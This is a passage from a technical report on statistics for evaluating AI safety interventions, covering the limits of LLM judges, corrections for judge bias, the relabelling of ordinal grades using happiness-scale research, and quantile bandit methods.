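They also tested a betting method that needs no such hypotheses. It pays for a label on every case and drops a candidate once a gambler betting on a rival has won enough. It made one mistake in 90,000 runs but cost 221,201 units on average. Some of these runs had much smaller gaps between the candidates, so the costs aren't directly comparable. The hypotheses therefore provide much of the evidence in the table, and a safety team with 16 new interventions would find it hard to justify such a short list of hypotheses.

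### The two-for-one limit

Better intervals and allocation rules can't make a poor judge much more useful. Dorner and colleagues ask how far model scores can reduce the number of human pass-or-fail judgments needed to measure one candidate's pass rate. They prove that if people judge a random sample of outputs, no unbiased method can make each human judgment worth more than

1/(1 − ρ²)

ordinary ones, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the candidate passes. An unlimited supply of model scores then can't do more than double the value of the human judgments.

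The reason is that such a judge can't predict human verdicts any better than always guessing "pass", which is wrong on a share 1 − b of outputs if the pass rate is b. If people pass a share r of the outputs to which the judge gives a particular verdict, the best single guess for that group is wrong on a share r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller. The variance of the human verdicts in the group, r(1 − r), is at least half of that smaller share. Across all outputs, these best guesses are wrong on a share of at least 1 − b, so the judge leaves a variance of at least (1 − b)/2 unexplained. The total variance, b(1 − b), is therefore at most 2b times the unexplained variance.

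For a candidate whose outputs are harmless 90% of the time, the limit is thus 1.8. If the judge agrees with people on at most 90% of outputs, 1,600 human judgments combined with the judge's are worth at most 2,880 human judgments alone. This condition may be common in safety work, where most outputs are harmless and even experts often disagree, as the clinicians in OpenAI's review did.

Agreement with people is also a poor guide to how many human judgments a model judge can save. Suppose a judge passes a random 90% of this candidate's outputs without reading them. It has no bias on average and agrees with people 82% of the time, but its verdicts save no human judgments.

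Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings for models from 2023 and 2024 on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the savings factor stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities raised the factor to slightly above two for a candidate five points less accurate than the judge. Today's judges are far better, but the candidates have improved too, and the theorem depends only on how the two compare.

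The limit is looser if judging an output is easier than producing a good one. If a judge makes mistakes ε times as often as the candidate fails, with ε below 1, the limit on prediction-powered inference becomes 2/ε. For example, if the candidate fails on 10% of outputs and the judge is wrong on 2%, each human judgment could be as informative as up to ten without the judge. Recognizing a harmful reply may often be easier than avoiding one, so a specialised harm classifier could reach this range, though the team would need human judgments to check.

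### When a calibrated judge beats human judgments alone

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different correction. They describe the judge by its *sensitivity* q₁, the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, and its *specificity* q₀, the share of unacceptable outputs that it fails. If a candidate's true pass rate is θ, the judge passes a share p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). Solving for θ gives

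θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. People judge a *calibration set* of outputs to estimate q₀ and q₁, and the model judge alone scores the rest.

Lee and colleagues' variance formula shows when this helps. If the judge is right with probability q on both kinds of output, model scores are unlimited and people judge m random outputs, the variance of the estimate is about

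q(1 − q) / (m(2q − 1)²),

compared with θ(1 − θ)/m when the team uses only the m human judgments. For a candidate that is harmless 90% of the time, each human judgment is then worth this many ordinary ones:

| Judge's accuracy | Lee and colleagues' correction | Best possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 98% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Lee and colleagues' correction, which calibrates the judge on random outputs, beats human judgments alone only if the judge is right at least 93% of the time. The best correction also counts the human judgments as direct evidence about the candidate, so it always makes each one worth exactly one more human judgment than Lee and colleagues' correction does. When the two-for-one limit applies, Lee and colleagues' correction therefore makes each human judgment worth at most one, and never beats averaging the human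 judgments.

The team can do somewhat better if the judge's two error rates differ. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten harmful and ten harmless outputs, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. But harmful outputs are rare, so people may have to read many harmless ones to find them.

This correction has higher variance, but it stays unbiased when acceptable outputs are more common in the calibration set than in the test, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can become biased in that situation.

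Calibrating the judge once and applying the result to all 16 candidates would not change their ranking, because the same q₀ and q₁ would rescale every candidate's raw score in the same way. To correct the error in the example of A and B, the team has to learn that the judge catches 70% of A's harmful outputs but only 50% of B's. With 100 audits of each candidate, people would find about ten harmful outputs from each. A catch rate based on ten outputs has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, which is too large to reveal the 20-point difference reliably.

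### A taste for elaborate answers

Model judges are often biased toward longer or more elaborate answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that adding this bias to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't correct for it, because the judge's comparisons can't be used to estimate the bias along with the candidates' quality.

In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers item a, shown first, to item b are

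θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ.

Here θ is an item's quality, and x is 1 if the item is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The coefficient c measures the judge's bias toward elaborate items, and κ measures its bias toward whichever item it sees first. If we add any number δ to the quality of every elaborate item and subtract δ from c, the difference in quality changes by δ(xₐ − x_b) and the bias term changes by −δ(xₐ − x_b). These cancel, so the probability of every possible comparison stays the same.

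Suppose an elaborate answer has quality 1.0, a terse one has quality 1.5, and the judge's bias adds 1.0 for elaboration. Ignoring any effect of order, the log-odds in favour of the elaborate answer are 1.0 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 0.5. They would also be 0.5 if the elaborate answer had quality 2.0 and the judge had no bias. The terse answer is better in the first case and the elaborate one in the second, but no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Swapping the order of the answers does reveal the order effect, κ. Xu and colleagues confirmed this ambiguity on 48 sets of real comparisons, where changing c and refitting the qualities did not change how well the model fitted the data, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

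Fitting this model still produces a value for c, but the value comes from the prior. The usual prior treats quality as unrelated to elaboration, so any part of an item's apparent quality that correlates with elaboration counts as bias. The result is useful if that assumption is roughly true. In simulations, correcting for this bias began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setting. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better. With a correction for length, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

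Xu and colleagues then tested 15 model judges where the assumption held by design. Each set had 30 answers made of true and false statements, and only five answers were entirely true. The researchers made some answers elaborate by adding authoritative-sounding phrases without content, regardless of how many statements were true. The correction helped five judges by at least 20 points:

| Judge | Best five found, uncorrected | Best five found, corrected |
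|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% |

Only the gains for Llama and Qwen were statistically significant, because the other three judges were tested on just three to five sets each. A simpler correction that removes the effect of length from the final scores worked equally well. Seven stronger judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, picked all the best answers without correction, though some were tested on only one or two sets. The correction reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's result from 93% to 87%.

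A safety team usually does better by paying for a stronger judge. In Xu and colleagues' cost comparison, GPT-5.1 found all five best answers for about $0.42, roughly the price of two human reviews at Ao and colleagues' rates. But true and false statements are easier to count than subtle harms, so a judge that finds every best answer in this test may still be biased on safety questions.

Xu and colleagues propose two ways to get the missing information. One uses *anchors*, which are comparisons with trusted answers from people or a stronger judge. The team applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more anchors, this test never turned the correction on in 6,000 trials where it would have done harm. The trials reused the same 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 6%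 of sets. The test also often leaves the correction off when it would help, turning it on in only 34% of those trials with ten anchors and 59% with 40. Forty human comparisons would take 2.5% of the running example's budget.

The other remedy is to show the judge the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. If the rewriting leaves quality unchanged, θ cancels when the judge compares the two, and the log-odds in favour of the elaborate version are c, plus or minus κ. With 40 pieces of content in two versions each, the comparisons gave strong evidence about c, but they gave none if the model treated the versions as separate items. This design needs no human labels, but its assumption about quality can fail. For example, in a reply to someone in distress, a longer and warmer answer may be better.

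### Asking the same judge again

A model judge can also give the same output different scores each time it is asked. The team can reduce this noise by averaging repeated scores. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) shows how to divide a fixed number of queries among outputs to minimize the largest error in any output's average score.

If σᵢ² is the variance of the judge's scores for output i, and nᵢ is the number of scores so far, the variance of the average is σᵢ²/nᵢ. Their rule always sends the next query to the output where this is largest. After B queries, output i has received about B × σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² of them, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within

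√(2 × Σσᵢ² × ln(2K/δ) / B)

of the judge's long-run average for that output. Since the variances are unknown in practice, a second version of the rule first queries every output a few times. It then uses a cautiously high estimate of each variance, so that a few similar scores by chance don't make it neglect an output.

Suppose one of ten outputs gets scores with a variance of 1 and the other nine have a variance of 0.01. Dividing the queries in proportion to variance would give the noisy output about 92% of them. Dividing them equally would give it only 10%, so the same accuracy would take about nine times as many queries. The savings are smaller on real data. On a dataset of chatbot answers with human ratings, Saha and colleagues report reaching the same worst-case error with almost half the queries that the closest practical alternatives needed.

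The analysis assumes that the judge's errors average to zero for each output. If a judge consistently gives an output a 4 when people would give it a 2, repeated scoring only measures the 4 more precisely. It can still make each audit more valuable, because a less noisy score predicts the human verdict better. Suppose half the variance in a judge's scores is noise, and without the noise the scores would have a 0.7 correlation with human verdicts. Each human judgment is then worth at most 1.3 ordinary ones with one score per output, and at most 1.8 with an average of ten. At a cent per score, the nine extra scores cost nine cents per output, whether or not anyone audits it. If people audit one output in ten, that comes to $0.90 per audit, which is reasonable when an expert judgment costs $5 but not when it costs $0.20.

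## What does a coarse grade leave undetermined?

A grade shows that one output is better than another, but not by how much. The usual average treats the steps between adjacent grades as equal, and that assumption can determine which candidate wins.

Suppose candidate A gets a 1 on 10% of its outputs and a 5 on the other 90%, while candidate B gets a 4 on half of its outputs and a 5 on the other half. A has the higher average, 4.6 to 4.5. But if a 1 stands for something like a reply that encourages suicide, the team may decide to count it as −10. The grades are still in the same order, but A's average drops to 3.5, below B's 4.5.

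*Relabelling* means replacing the numbers attached to grades with others in the same order. Much of the research on it comes from economists who study happiness surveys. *The Analysis of Human Feelings* (Bloem and Oswald, 2021) compares an extreme pair of people, one very dissatisfied and one very satisfied, with a moderate pair, one dissatisfied and one satisfied. If the four answers count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the pairs have equal averages. The moderate pair has the higher average if they count as 0, 1.75, 2.5 and 3, and the extreme pair does if they count as 0, 0.5, 1.25 and 3.

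### When relabelling can't change the winner

Let ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ < … < ℓ₅ be the numbers attached to the five grades, and let S(k) be the share of a candidate's outputs graded above k. An output with a grade of 3 is worth ℓ₁ plus the step from 1 to 2 and the step from 2 to 3. Each step therefore counts once for every output graded above it, and the candidate's average is ℓ₁ + Σ (ℓₖ₊₁ − ℓₖ) S(k). Subtracting B's average from A's gives

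Σ (ℓₖ₊₁ − ℓₖ) × (S_A(k) − S_B(k)), where k runs from 1 to 4.

Because the steps are all positive, if A's share is at least as high as B's at every cut-off, no term is negative and A's average can't be lower under any relabelling. If A's share is lower at even one cut-off, the team can stretch that step until its negative term outweighs all the others, and B's average is higher. So A's average is at least as high as B's under every relabelling exactly when A's share is at least as high at every cut-off, a condition statisticians call *first-order stochastic dominance*. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, derive the same condition for surveys with any number of answers.

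Neither A nor B meets the condition:

| Cut-off | A's share above it | B's share above it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | −10 points |
| 2 | 90% | 100% | −10 points |
| 3 | 90% | 100% | −10 points |
| 4 | 90% | 50% | +40 points |

By the formula, A wins if 0.4 times the step from 4 to 5 is larger than 0.1 times the distance from 1 to 4. The team therefore only has to decide whether dropping from 4 to 1 is more than four times as bad as dropping from 5 to 4, without settling on all five numbers. If it is, B is better. An ordinary average treats the steps as equal, which makes the larger drop only three times as bad, so A has the higher average.

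A team that cannot name a ratio may still be sure that some steps matter more than others. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for using such partial knowledge. The method ranks one classifier above another only if its average is at least as high under every numerical labelling that fits the order of the outcomes and whatever is known about the differences between them. Suppose the team agrees that going from 1 to 2 matters at least as much as going from 3 to 5, and that each of the two middle steps matters at least as much as the top one. The distance from 1 to 4 is then at least four times the top step, so B is never behind A.

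### The quality behind the grades

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, treat each answer as a range on a continuous scale of hidden happiness. Similarly, a judge might give a 5 to every output whose quality is above some threshold, however far above. Even if one candidate has a larger share of outputs above every cut-off, quality could vary enough within grades that the other candidate has the higher average.

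In an empirical appendix to that article, Bond and Lang (2018) give the condition that rules this out when there are three categories and nothing is known about how quality varies within them. Candidate A must have no outputs in the lowest category, B must have none in the highest, and A's share of the highest category must be at least as large as B's share of the middle one. A must therefore still be at least as good as B after every one of B's outputs moves up a category. The same reasoning applies to five grades. The lead must be this large because two outputs with the same grade could be in either order, the lowest grade has no floor, and the highest has no ceiling. None of the happiness comparisons that Bond and Lang checked met the condition.

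The usual way around this is *ordered probit*, a model in which each candidate's hidden quality follows a normal distribution and judges divide it into grades at the same thresholds. The standard version assumes every candidate has the same standard deviation. One candidate's curve is then a shifted copy of another's, so the candidate with the higher mean is more likely to exceed any given level of quality, and stretching the scale cannot reverse their order.

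If the standard deviations differ, though, the cumulative curves cross. With averages μ_A and μ_B and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, they cross at a quality of

(μ_B σ_A − μ_A σ_B) / (σ_A − σ_B).

One candidate is ahead at cut-offs below a certain point, and the other is ahead at cut-offs above it. Stretching the hidden scale far enough on one side of that point reverses which candidate has the higher average. Every output keeps its grade, so the stretched scale fits the data exactly as well as the original.

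Bond and Lang (2014), in a working paper with the same title, illustrate this with Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that offered families in public housing vouchers to move to lower-poverty areas. Of those who moved, 26.2% said they were very happy, 56.4% pretty happy and 17.4% not too happy. In the control group, the shares were 24.2%, 47.0% and 28.8%. More of the movers were very happy, and more were at least pretty happy, so no scores that keep the three answers in order can give the control group the higher average. But a normal model with thresholds at 0 and 1 gives the movers an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 0.44 and 0.79 for the control group. The cumulative curves cross at 1.20, inside the "very happy" range, and the control group has a larger share above that point. If differences in happiness above that level are large enough, the control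 group is happier on average.

A smoother transformation can have the same effect. If hidden quality q becomes exp(cq), a candidate's average becomes exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), which increasingly rewards a large spread as c grows. Setting the two averages equal gives

c = 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²),

or about 1.33 for the housing experiment before rounding. Changing q to −exp(−cq) instead makes the differences largest at the bottom of the scale and penalizes a large spread. With these two kinds of transformation, Bond and Lang moved Ghana from first to 55th in a happiness ranking of 57 countries. Great Britain stayed between second and eighth.

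Bond and Lang point out that the order is secure only if the spreads are exactly equal, which a statistical test can never confirm. Their tests rejected equality in every case. Safety interventions probably differ in spread too, since some make a model more consistent and others improve most outputs but occasionally cause a serious failure.

Letting the spreads differ can also give strange results. In one of Bond and Lang's examples, 20% of one group are very happy, 25% pretty happy and 55% not too happy, while the shares in another group are 15%, 30% and 55%. The first group is at least as happy at every cut-off, yet its estimated average is lower (−0.18 compared with −0.14). Its larger share of very happy people implies a wider curve, and since more than half of each group is in the lowest category, widening the curve lowers the average. Candidate A is an extreme case because it never gets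 a 2, 3 or 4, so only an infinitely wide normal curve matches its grades. Since 90% of that curve lies above the top threshold, A's estimated quality is infinite, even though a tenth of its outputs get the worst grade.

Bond and Lang accept that these problems disappear if we care about the categories themselves. If a 1 means that the model gave working instructions for a weapon, the team may care only about how often that happens. They also suggest that researchers might agree on limits to the shape of the hidden scale. One such limit, which they call the "Tolstoy assumption", is that unhappiness varies far more than happiness. A similar assumption seems natural for safety, since the worst replies can lead to deaths while the best are only somewhat more helpful than good ones. That assumption would favour B over A if the difference was large enough.

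### Summaries that relabelling can't change

The team can summarize the grades using only their order, without assigning them numbers. The simplest such summary is a *cut-off share*, the share of outputs graded above some level. Another is a *quantile*. The 5% quantile is the lowest grade for which at least 5% of a candidate's outputs receive that grade or lower, and the 50% quantile is the median.

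The third is the *chance of outranking*, the probability that a random output from one candidate gets a higher grade than a random output from the other, with a tie counting as half. A gets a 5 and B a 4 with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Both get a 5 with probability 45%, half of which counts for A. A's chance of outranking B is therefore 45% + 22.5% = 67.5%.

Even though relabelling changes none of these summaries, they disagree about A and B:

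| Summary | A | B | Better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share graded 4 or 5 | 90% | 100% | B |
| Share graded 5 | 90% | 50% | A |
| 5% quantile | 1 | 4 | B |
| Median | 5 | 4 | A |
| Chance of outranking the other | 67.5% | 32.5% | A |

The choice between them is a judgment about which harms matter. If a 1 is a reply that could get someone killed, the team should probably look at the share of 1s or a low quantile, and choose B. If a 1 is only an unnecessary refusal, it may care more about how many users get the best reply, and choose A. It should decide before it sees the grades, because afterwards it could pick whichever summary favours the candidate it already likes. (Some bandit algorithms search directly for the best candidate by one of these summaries.)

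Each summary omits information that could matter. A candidate that gets a 1 on 49% of its outputs and a 5 on the rest has a median of 5, higher than B's. If the team counts only the share of outputs graded above 1, a candidate that always gets a 2 scores 100%. The chance of outranking doesn't depend on how far apart the two grades are, so a 1 against a 4 counts the same as a 4 against a 5.

Differences in quality within a grade can also matter. The 67.5% is correct only if, when both outputs get a 5, each is equally likely to be the better one. If B's 5s were all better than A's, A's chance of having the better output would be 45%, and if they were all worse, it would be 90%. The cut-off shares don't have this problem as long as the judges use the same thresholds.

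Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, recommend ranking groups by their medians, because the data can determine the order of the medians even when they can't determine the order of the averages. Stretching the hidden scale moves the medians but never changes their order. In a normal distribution the median equals the average, so researchers can treat their existing ordered probit estimates as estimates of medians. But if both medians fall within the same grade, their order still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, as in Bond and Lang's example, where 55% of each group is in the lowest category.

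Bloem and Oswald suggest converting the answers to pass or fail at cut-offs around the median and checking whether the result holds. The median of A's and B's combined grades is 5, so the nearest cut-off separates the 5s from everything else. At that cut-off, 90% of A's grades pass, against 50% of B's, but a 1 counts the same as any other grade below 5. Bloem and Oswald chose the median because it leaves plenty of data on both sides, but they also allow other cut-offs. A safety team would usually want one near the bottom of the scale.

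### How uneven real scales are

In theory, relabelling a scale can make the gap between any two adjacent grades arbitrarily large, but judges may not use the scale that unevenly. Kaiser and Vendrik argue that most reversals of findings in happiness research require a strongly uneven scale, while people seem to use scales fairly evenly.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) measured this unevenness by scaling the steps to add up to 1, calculating their standard deviation, and dividing it by its largest possible value. The result is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. They asked 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then to arrange 11 sliders on a line to show how far apart they had taken the possible answers to be. The sliders started in random positions, which have an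 average unevenness of about 0.3.

The average unevenness was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on whom the researchers excluded and how they corrected for careless answers. More than a third of those who passed the attention and comprehension checks said they wanted equal steps, and few had an unevenness above 0.5. Other methods, such as comparing how people rate their own height with their actual height, gave averages from 0.12 to 0.24.

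Even this mild unevenness can reverse the order of A and B. They tie at an unevenness of only 0.067, when the step from 4 to 5 covers 20% of the scale instead of 25% and the other three steps are equal. At an unevenness of 0.2, the top step could cover anything from 10% to 40% of the scale, so A could be anywhere from 0.2 points behind B to 0.4 points ahead on a scale that still runs from 1 to 5. If A got a 1 on only 5% of its outputs, its lead with equal steps would be 0.3 points, and cancelling that lead would take an unevenness of 0.2.

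Most published results are harder to reverse than that. Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some relabelling could reverse the direction of about 60% of them, but only about 25% could be reversed by a relabelling whose unevenness was within the measured range. Almost none of the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level could be reversed this way. The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable. A safety team may therefore be able to trust that one candidate is better than another, but not that it is twice as large an improvement.

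Statistical significance doesn't protect the comparison of A and B in the same way. With 5,000 judgments of each, A's lead of 0.1 points would be more than five standard errors, but counting the step between the top two grades as slightly smaller would still reverse it. More judgments make the shares at each cut-off more precise, but some cut-offs would still favor A and others B. The danger is greatest when an intervention improves most outputs but makes a few much worse, so the team should check all four cut-offs before relying on an average.

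The evidence on how people use scales also can't determine how much the team should care about each grade. Counting a 1 as −10 is an unevenness of 0.73, far more than most people showed in the slider experiment. But the team might choose that number because a disastrous reply does far more damage than a mediocre one, even if its judges saw the five grades as evenly spaced. Kaiser and Vendrik distinguish sharply between this reason for giving the bottom of a scale more weight and the possibility that judges space the grades unevenly. A survey of how people use scales is evidence only about the spacing.

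Kaiser and Vendrik also respond to Bond and Lang's claim about hidden quality within each grade, calling reversals that depend on such differences "highly speculative" because nobody observes them. In an earlier version of their paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) state that the grades give the right order as long as differences within grades do not outweigh opposing differences between grades. An intervention would violate this condition if it lifted a few outputs from 3 to 4 but made most of the others slightly worse without changing their grades.

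In the 2026 version of their paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur report nearly identical results whether people answered in whole numbers or on a continuous scale. That is reassuring for life satisfaction, but a continuous scale from 1 to 5 wouldn't show how bad the worst outputs are if judges gave all of them a 1. The team could learn more by splitting the lowest grade into several levels of severity.

Response times may also help. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) confirmed with an online survey experiment that they contain information about the hidden scale. People tend to decide faster when they are further from a threshold, so a judge who gives a 1 immediately has probably seen something worse than a judge who hesitates between 1 and 2. A safety team could record response times easily, but they would be hard to interpret because judges also take longer to read long replies.

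### When judges draw the lines differently

So far, we have assumed that all judges use the same thresholds. Bond and Lang tested this assumption for groups of survey respondents wherever there were more than three possible answers, and rejected it every time. Their tests assumed that underlying happiness is normally or log-normally distributed. With only three answers, a survey can't show whether one group is happier or just has lower standards for calling itself happy.

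A safety team can have each judge grade an equal share of every candidate's outputs, so that strict judges don't put any candidate at a disadvantage. Researchers who compare life ratings across countries can't do this, because people rate their own lives. If strict judges happen to get most of B's outputs, no choice of summary can correct for their strictness.

Even with a balanced design, the judges' thresholds affect what the grades mean. Suppose B's outputs are all equally good, but half the judges call that quality a 4 and the other half a 5. B then gets half 4s and half 5s, as could a candidate whose outputs vary in quality. The lenient judges give B only 5s, so by their grades B is at least as good as A at every cut-off. The strict judges give B only 4s, and by their grades neither candidate dominates. Pooling the grades hides that half the judges have a clear reason to choose B.

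To find out which explanation is right, the team can have several judges grade some of the same outputs. The variation comes from the judges' thresholds if the same judges always give the 5s, and from B if the judges agree on which outputs deserve a 5.

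## Which guarantees hold when only the order of grades counts?

Most guarantees for bandit methods and sequential tests concern an average, and changing the numbers assigned to the grades can change which candidate has the highest average, even when the order of the grades stays the same. A team that trusts only that order has to compare candidates by another measure, such as the share of grades that reach a cut-off, a quantile, or the chance that one candidate outranks another. Only some of the guarantees carry over to these measures.

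### Pass or fail at a fixed cut-off

The simplest solution is to choose a cut-off before the trial, such as counting a 3 or higher as a pass, and record only passes and failures. Every result is then 0 or 1, so the bounds for sequential halving, the stopping rules of LUCB and Track-and-Stop, and the betting tests all apply. Relabelling the grades has no effect, because it never moves an output across the cut-off.

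However, the guarantee covers only that pass rate. In the earlier example, candidate A gets a 1 on 10% of its outputs and a 5 on the rest, while candidate B gets half 4s and half 5s. B has the higher pass rate if every grade above 1 passes, but A does if only a 5 passes. A method can find the winner in either case with a stated chance of error, but the team has to decide which pass rate matters.

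If the team picks the cut-off after seeing the grades, it must allow for having had four to choose from. For a fixed number of grades, this costs nothing. With m independent grades of a candidate, the chance that the observed share at or below *any* grade is off by more than c is at most

2 exp(−2mc²).

This is the *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* of 1956, with a constant that Pascal Massart improved in 1990. After 100 grades, all of a candidate's cut-off shares are within 14 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for a single pass rate, gives the same margin. For all 16 candidates at once, the margin is 18 points.

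The same inequality can show that one candidate has the higher average under every relabelling, provided its observed share exceeds the other's at every cut-off by more than their margins combined. But if one candidate gets a grade of 1 on 1% of its outputs and the other on 2%, margins this wide can't establish a lead at the lowest cut-off.

### Finding the highest quantile

To choose by quantile, the team fixes a share τ, such as 5%, and looks for the candidate with the highest τ-quantile. Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out in *Qualitative Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) that if the team knew the highest τ-quantile in advance, it could use that grade as the cut-off and treat the problem as pass or fail. In practice, the team has to find that grade from the same judgments it uses to choose.

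The *QPAC* method accepts a near-best candidate, meaning one whose quantile at level τ + ε is at least as high as the highest τ-quantile of any candidate. The tolerance ε is a share of outputs rather than a number of grades. Suppose τ is 5%, ε is two percentage points and the highest 5% quantile is a 4. A candidate that gets a 1 on 6% of its outputs and a 4 on the rest has a 5% quantile of 1, but it is near-best because its 7% quantile is a 4.

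QPAC needs an interval for each quantile. After m grades of each of K candidates, it uses the margin

c = √(ln(π²m²K/(3δ)) / (2m)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's true quantile at any level lies between its observed quantiles c below and c above that level, however often the team looks. If c is 0.10, for example, the true median lies between the observed 40% and 60% quantiles. QPAC then works as follows:

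1. Grade one more output from every remaining candidate and recalculate c.
2. Find the highest observed quantile at level τ − c and the highest at level τ + c. The best τ-quantile lies between these two grades.
3. Drop every candidate whose observed quantile at level τ + ε + c is below the lower of the two grades.
4. Choose a candidate if its observed quantile at level τ + ε − c is at least as high as the upper of the two grades. If there is none, return to step 1.

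For medians, this can take a manageable number of judgments. Suppose A is one of the 16 candidates and the team allows no tolerance. After about 46 grades of each candidate, c falls below 0.40. If 10% of A's observed grades are 1s and the rest are 5s, its observed quantile at level 0.50 − c is a 5. No candidate can have a higher median, so QPAC chooses A after about 740 judgments.

With 16 candidates and δ = 5%, QPAC can't drop any candidate based on its worst 5% of outputs (τ = 0.05) until it has about 4,800 grades of each, or more than 76,000 in total. Until then, the margin c is above 0.05, so the level τ − c is below zero and the lower limit for every candidate is the worst grade. The margin is still 0.28 after 100 grades of each candidate and 0.10 after 1,000. A and B differ so much at the bottom of the scale that an ordinary test of how often each gets a 1 would need only about 70 judgments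 of each. That test has a much weaker guarantee, since it covers one pair, one cut-off and one look at the results, but most of the difference in sample size comes from QPAC's wide margin.

In general, the number of judgments that QPAC needs is at most on the order of

Σ (1/gₖ²) × ln(K/(gₖδ)),

where gₖ is the larger of ε and candidate k's gap. The gap is also a share of outputs. It measures how far the team can raise the level for candidate k, beyond the tolerance, and lower it for the best candidates before k catches up. Szörényi and colleagues show that no method can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor, which is also how close elimination comes to the best possible result for numerical scores. The number of grades doesn't appear in the bound, so a team can split its lowest grade into several levels of severity without weakening the guarantee.

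A simulation also compared QPAC with Even-Dar and colleagues' elimination method on 15 candidates with pass-or-fail outcomes. One candidate passed 10 percentage points more often than the others and had both the highest quantile and the highest average. QPAC needed slightly fewer samples to find it when the tolerance was small, even though QPAC ignores the numbers and uses only the order of outcomes.

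### Narrower intervals for rare failures

QPAC uses the same margin for every quantile, even though a share near 5% is easier to measure than one near 50%. Howard and Ramdas take advantage of this in *QLUCB*, a version of LUCB for quantiles. For a quantile at level p, the margin after m grades is

1.5 √(p(1 − p)ℓ) + 0.8ℓ, where ℓ = (1.4 ln ln(2.1m) + ln(5K/δ)) / m.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the median but only 0.0475 for the 5% quantile. For 16 candidates and δ = 5%, the margins in percentage points are:

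| Quantile | Grades of each candidate | QPAC | QLUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 28 | 18 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Median | 100 | 28 | 31 |
| Median | 1,000 | 10 | 8 |

QLUCB's margin for the 5% quantile falls below five points after about 720 grades per candidate, compared with 4,800 for QPAC. Even 720 is too many for a team that can collect only 100 per candidate.

Like LUCB, QLUCB grades the candidate with the highest lower limit and the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when that lower limit is at least as high as that upper limit. If several rivals tie for the highest upper limit, it grades all of them. Ties are common with only five grades, so QLUCB may spread its judgments across many candidates at first.

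Howard and Ramdas compared the methods on ten simulated candidates with continuous scores. QLUCB needed at most a fifth as many samples as QPAC when it used a variant of these intervals that is usually narrower in practice. Most of the improvement came from the intervals rather than the rule for choosing what to judge.

Both methods run until they reach a given confidence, whereas the team in the running example has a fixed budget. Zhang and Ong's elimination method works with a fixed budget, but its error bound doesn't apply to grades.

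Equal division does have a guarantee for grades. Suppose the best candidate gets a 5 on more than 70% of its outputs and every rival gets one on less than 30%. With 100 grades per candidate, the probability that any observed share of 5s is more than 20 percentage points from its true value is at most 32 × exp(−8), or about 1.1%. If all the shares are within 20 points, only the best candidate has an observed median of 5. If the true shares are instead 60% and 40%, the same bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

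### When many outputs share the deciding grade

With no tolerance, QPAC may never stop, even when the answer is obvious. Suppose candidate C gets half 3s and half 4s, so none of its outputs has a higher grade than any of B's. A quantile is the lowest grade that covers the required share, so the median is 4 for B and 3 for C. But at any level just above 50%, C's quantile is 4, the same as B's lower limit. QPAC drops a candidate only if this quantile is strictly below that limit, so C stays. QPAC can't choose B either, because B's upper limit is 5 and its lower limit is 4.

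Nikolakakis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2020), in *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits*, solve this problem by dropping a candidate if its upper limit is equal to or below another candidate's lower limit. With 16 candidates, their method would drop C after about 30 grades of each candidate. They prove that the chance of dropping the best candidate is at most δ, assuming only one candidate is best.

They also redefine the gap to match, as the largest η for which the rival's quantile at level τ + η is no higher than the best candidate's at level τ − η. If this gap is zero, no method can reliably identify the best candidate. Suppose candidate D gets a 1 on exactly half of its outputs and a 5 on the rest, while candidate E always gets a 4. D's median is 1, so E is better. But if D got a 1 even slightly less than half the time, its median would be 5, and no number of judgments can rule that out.

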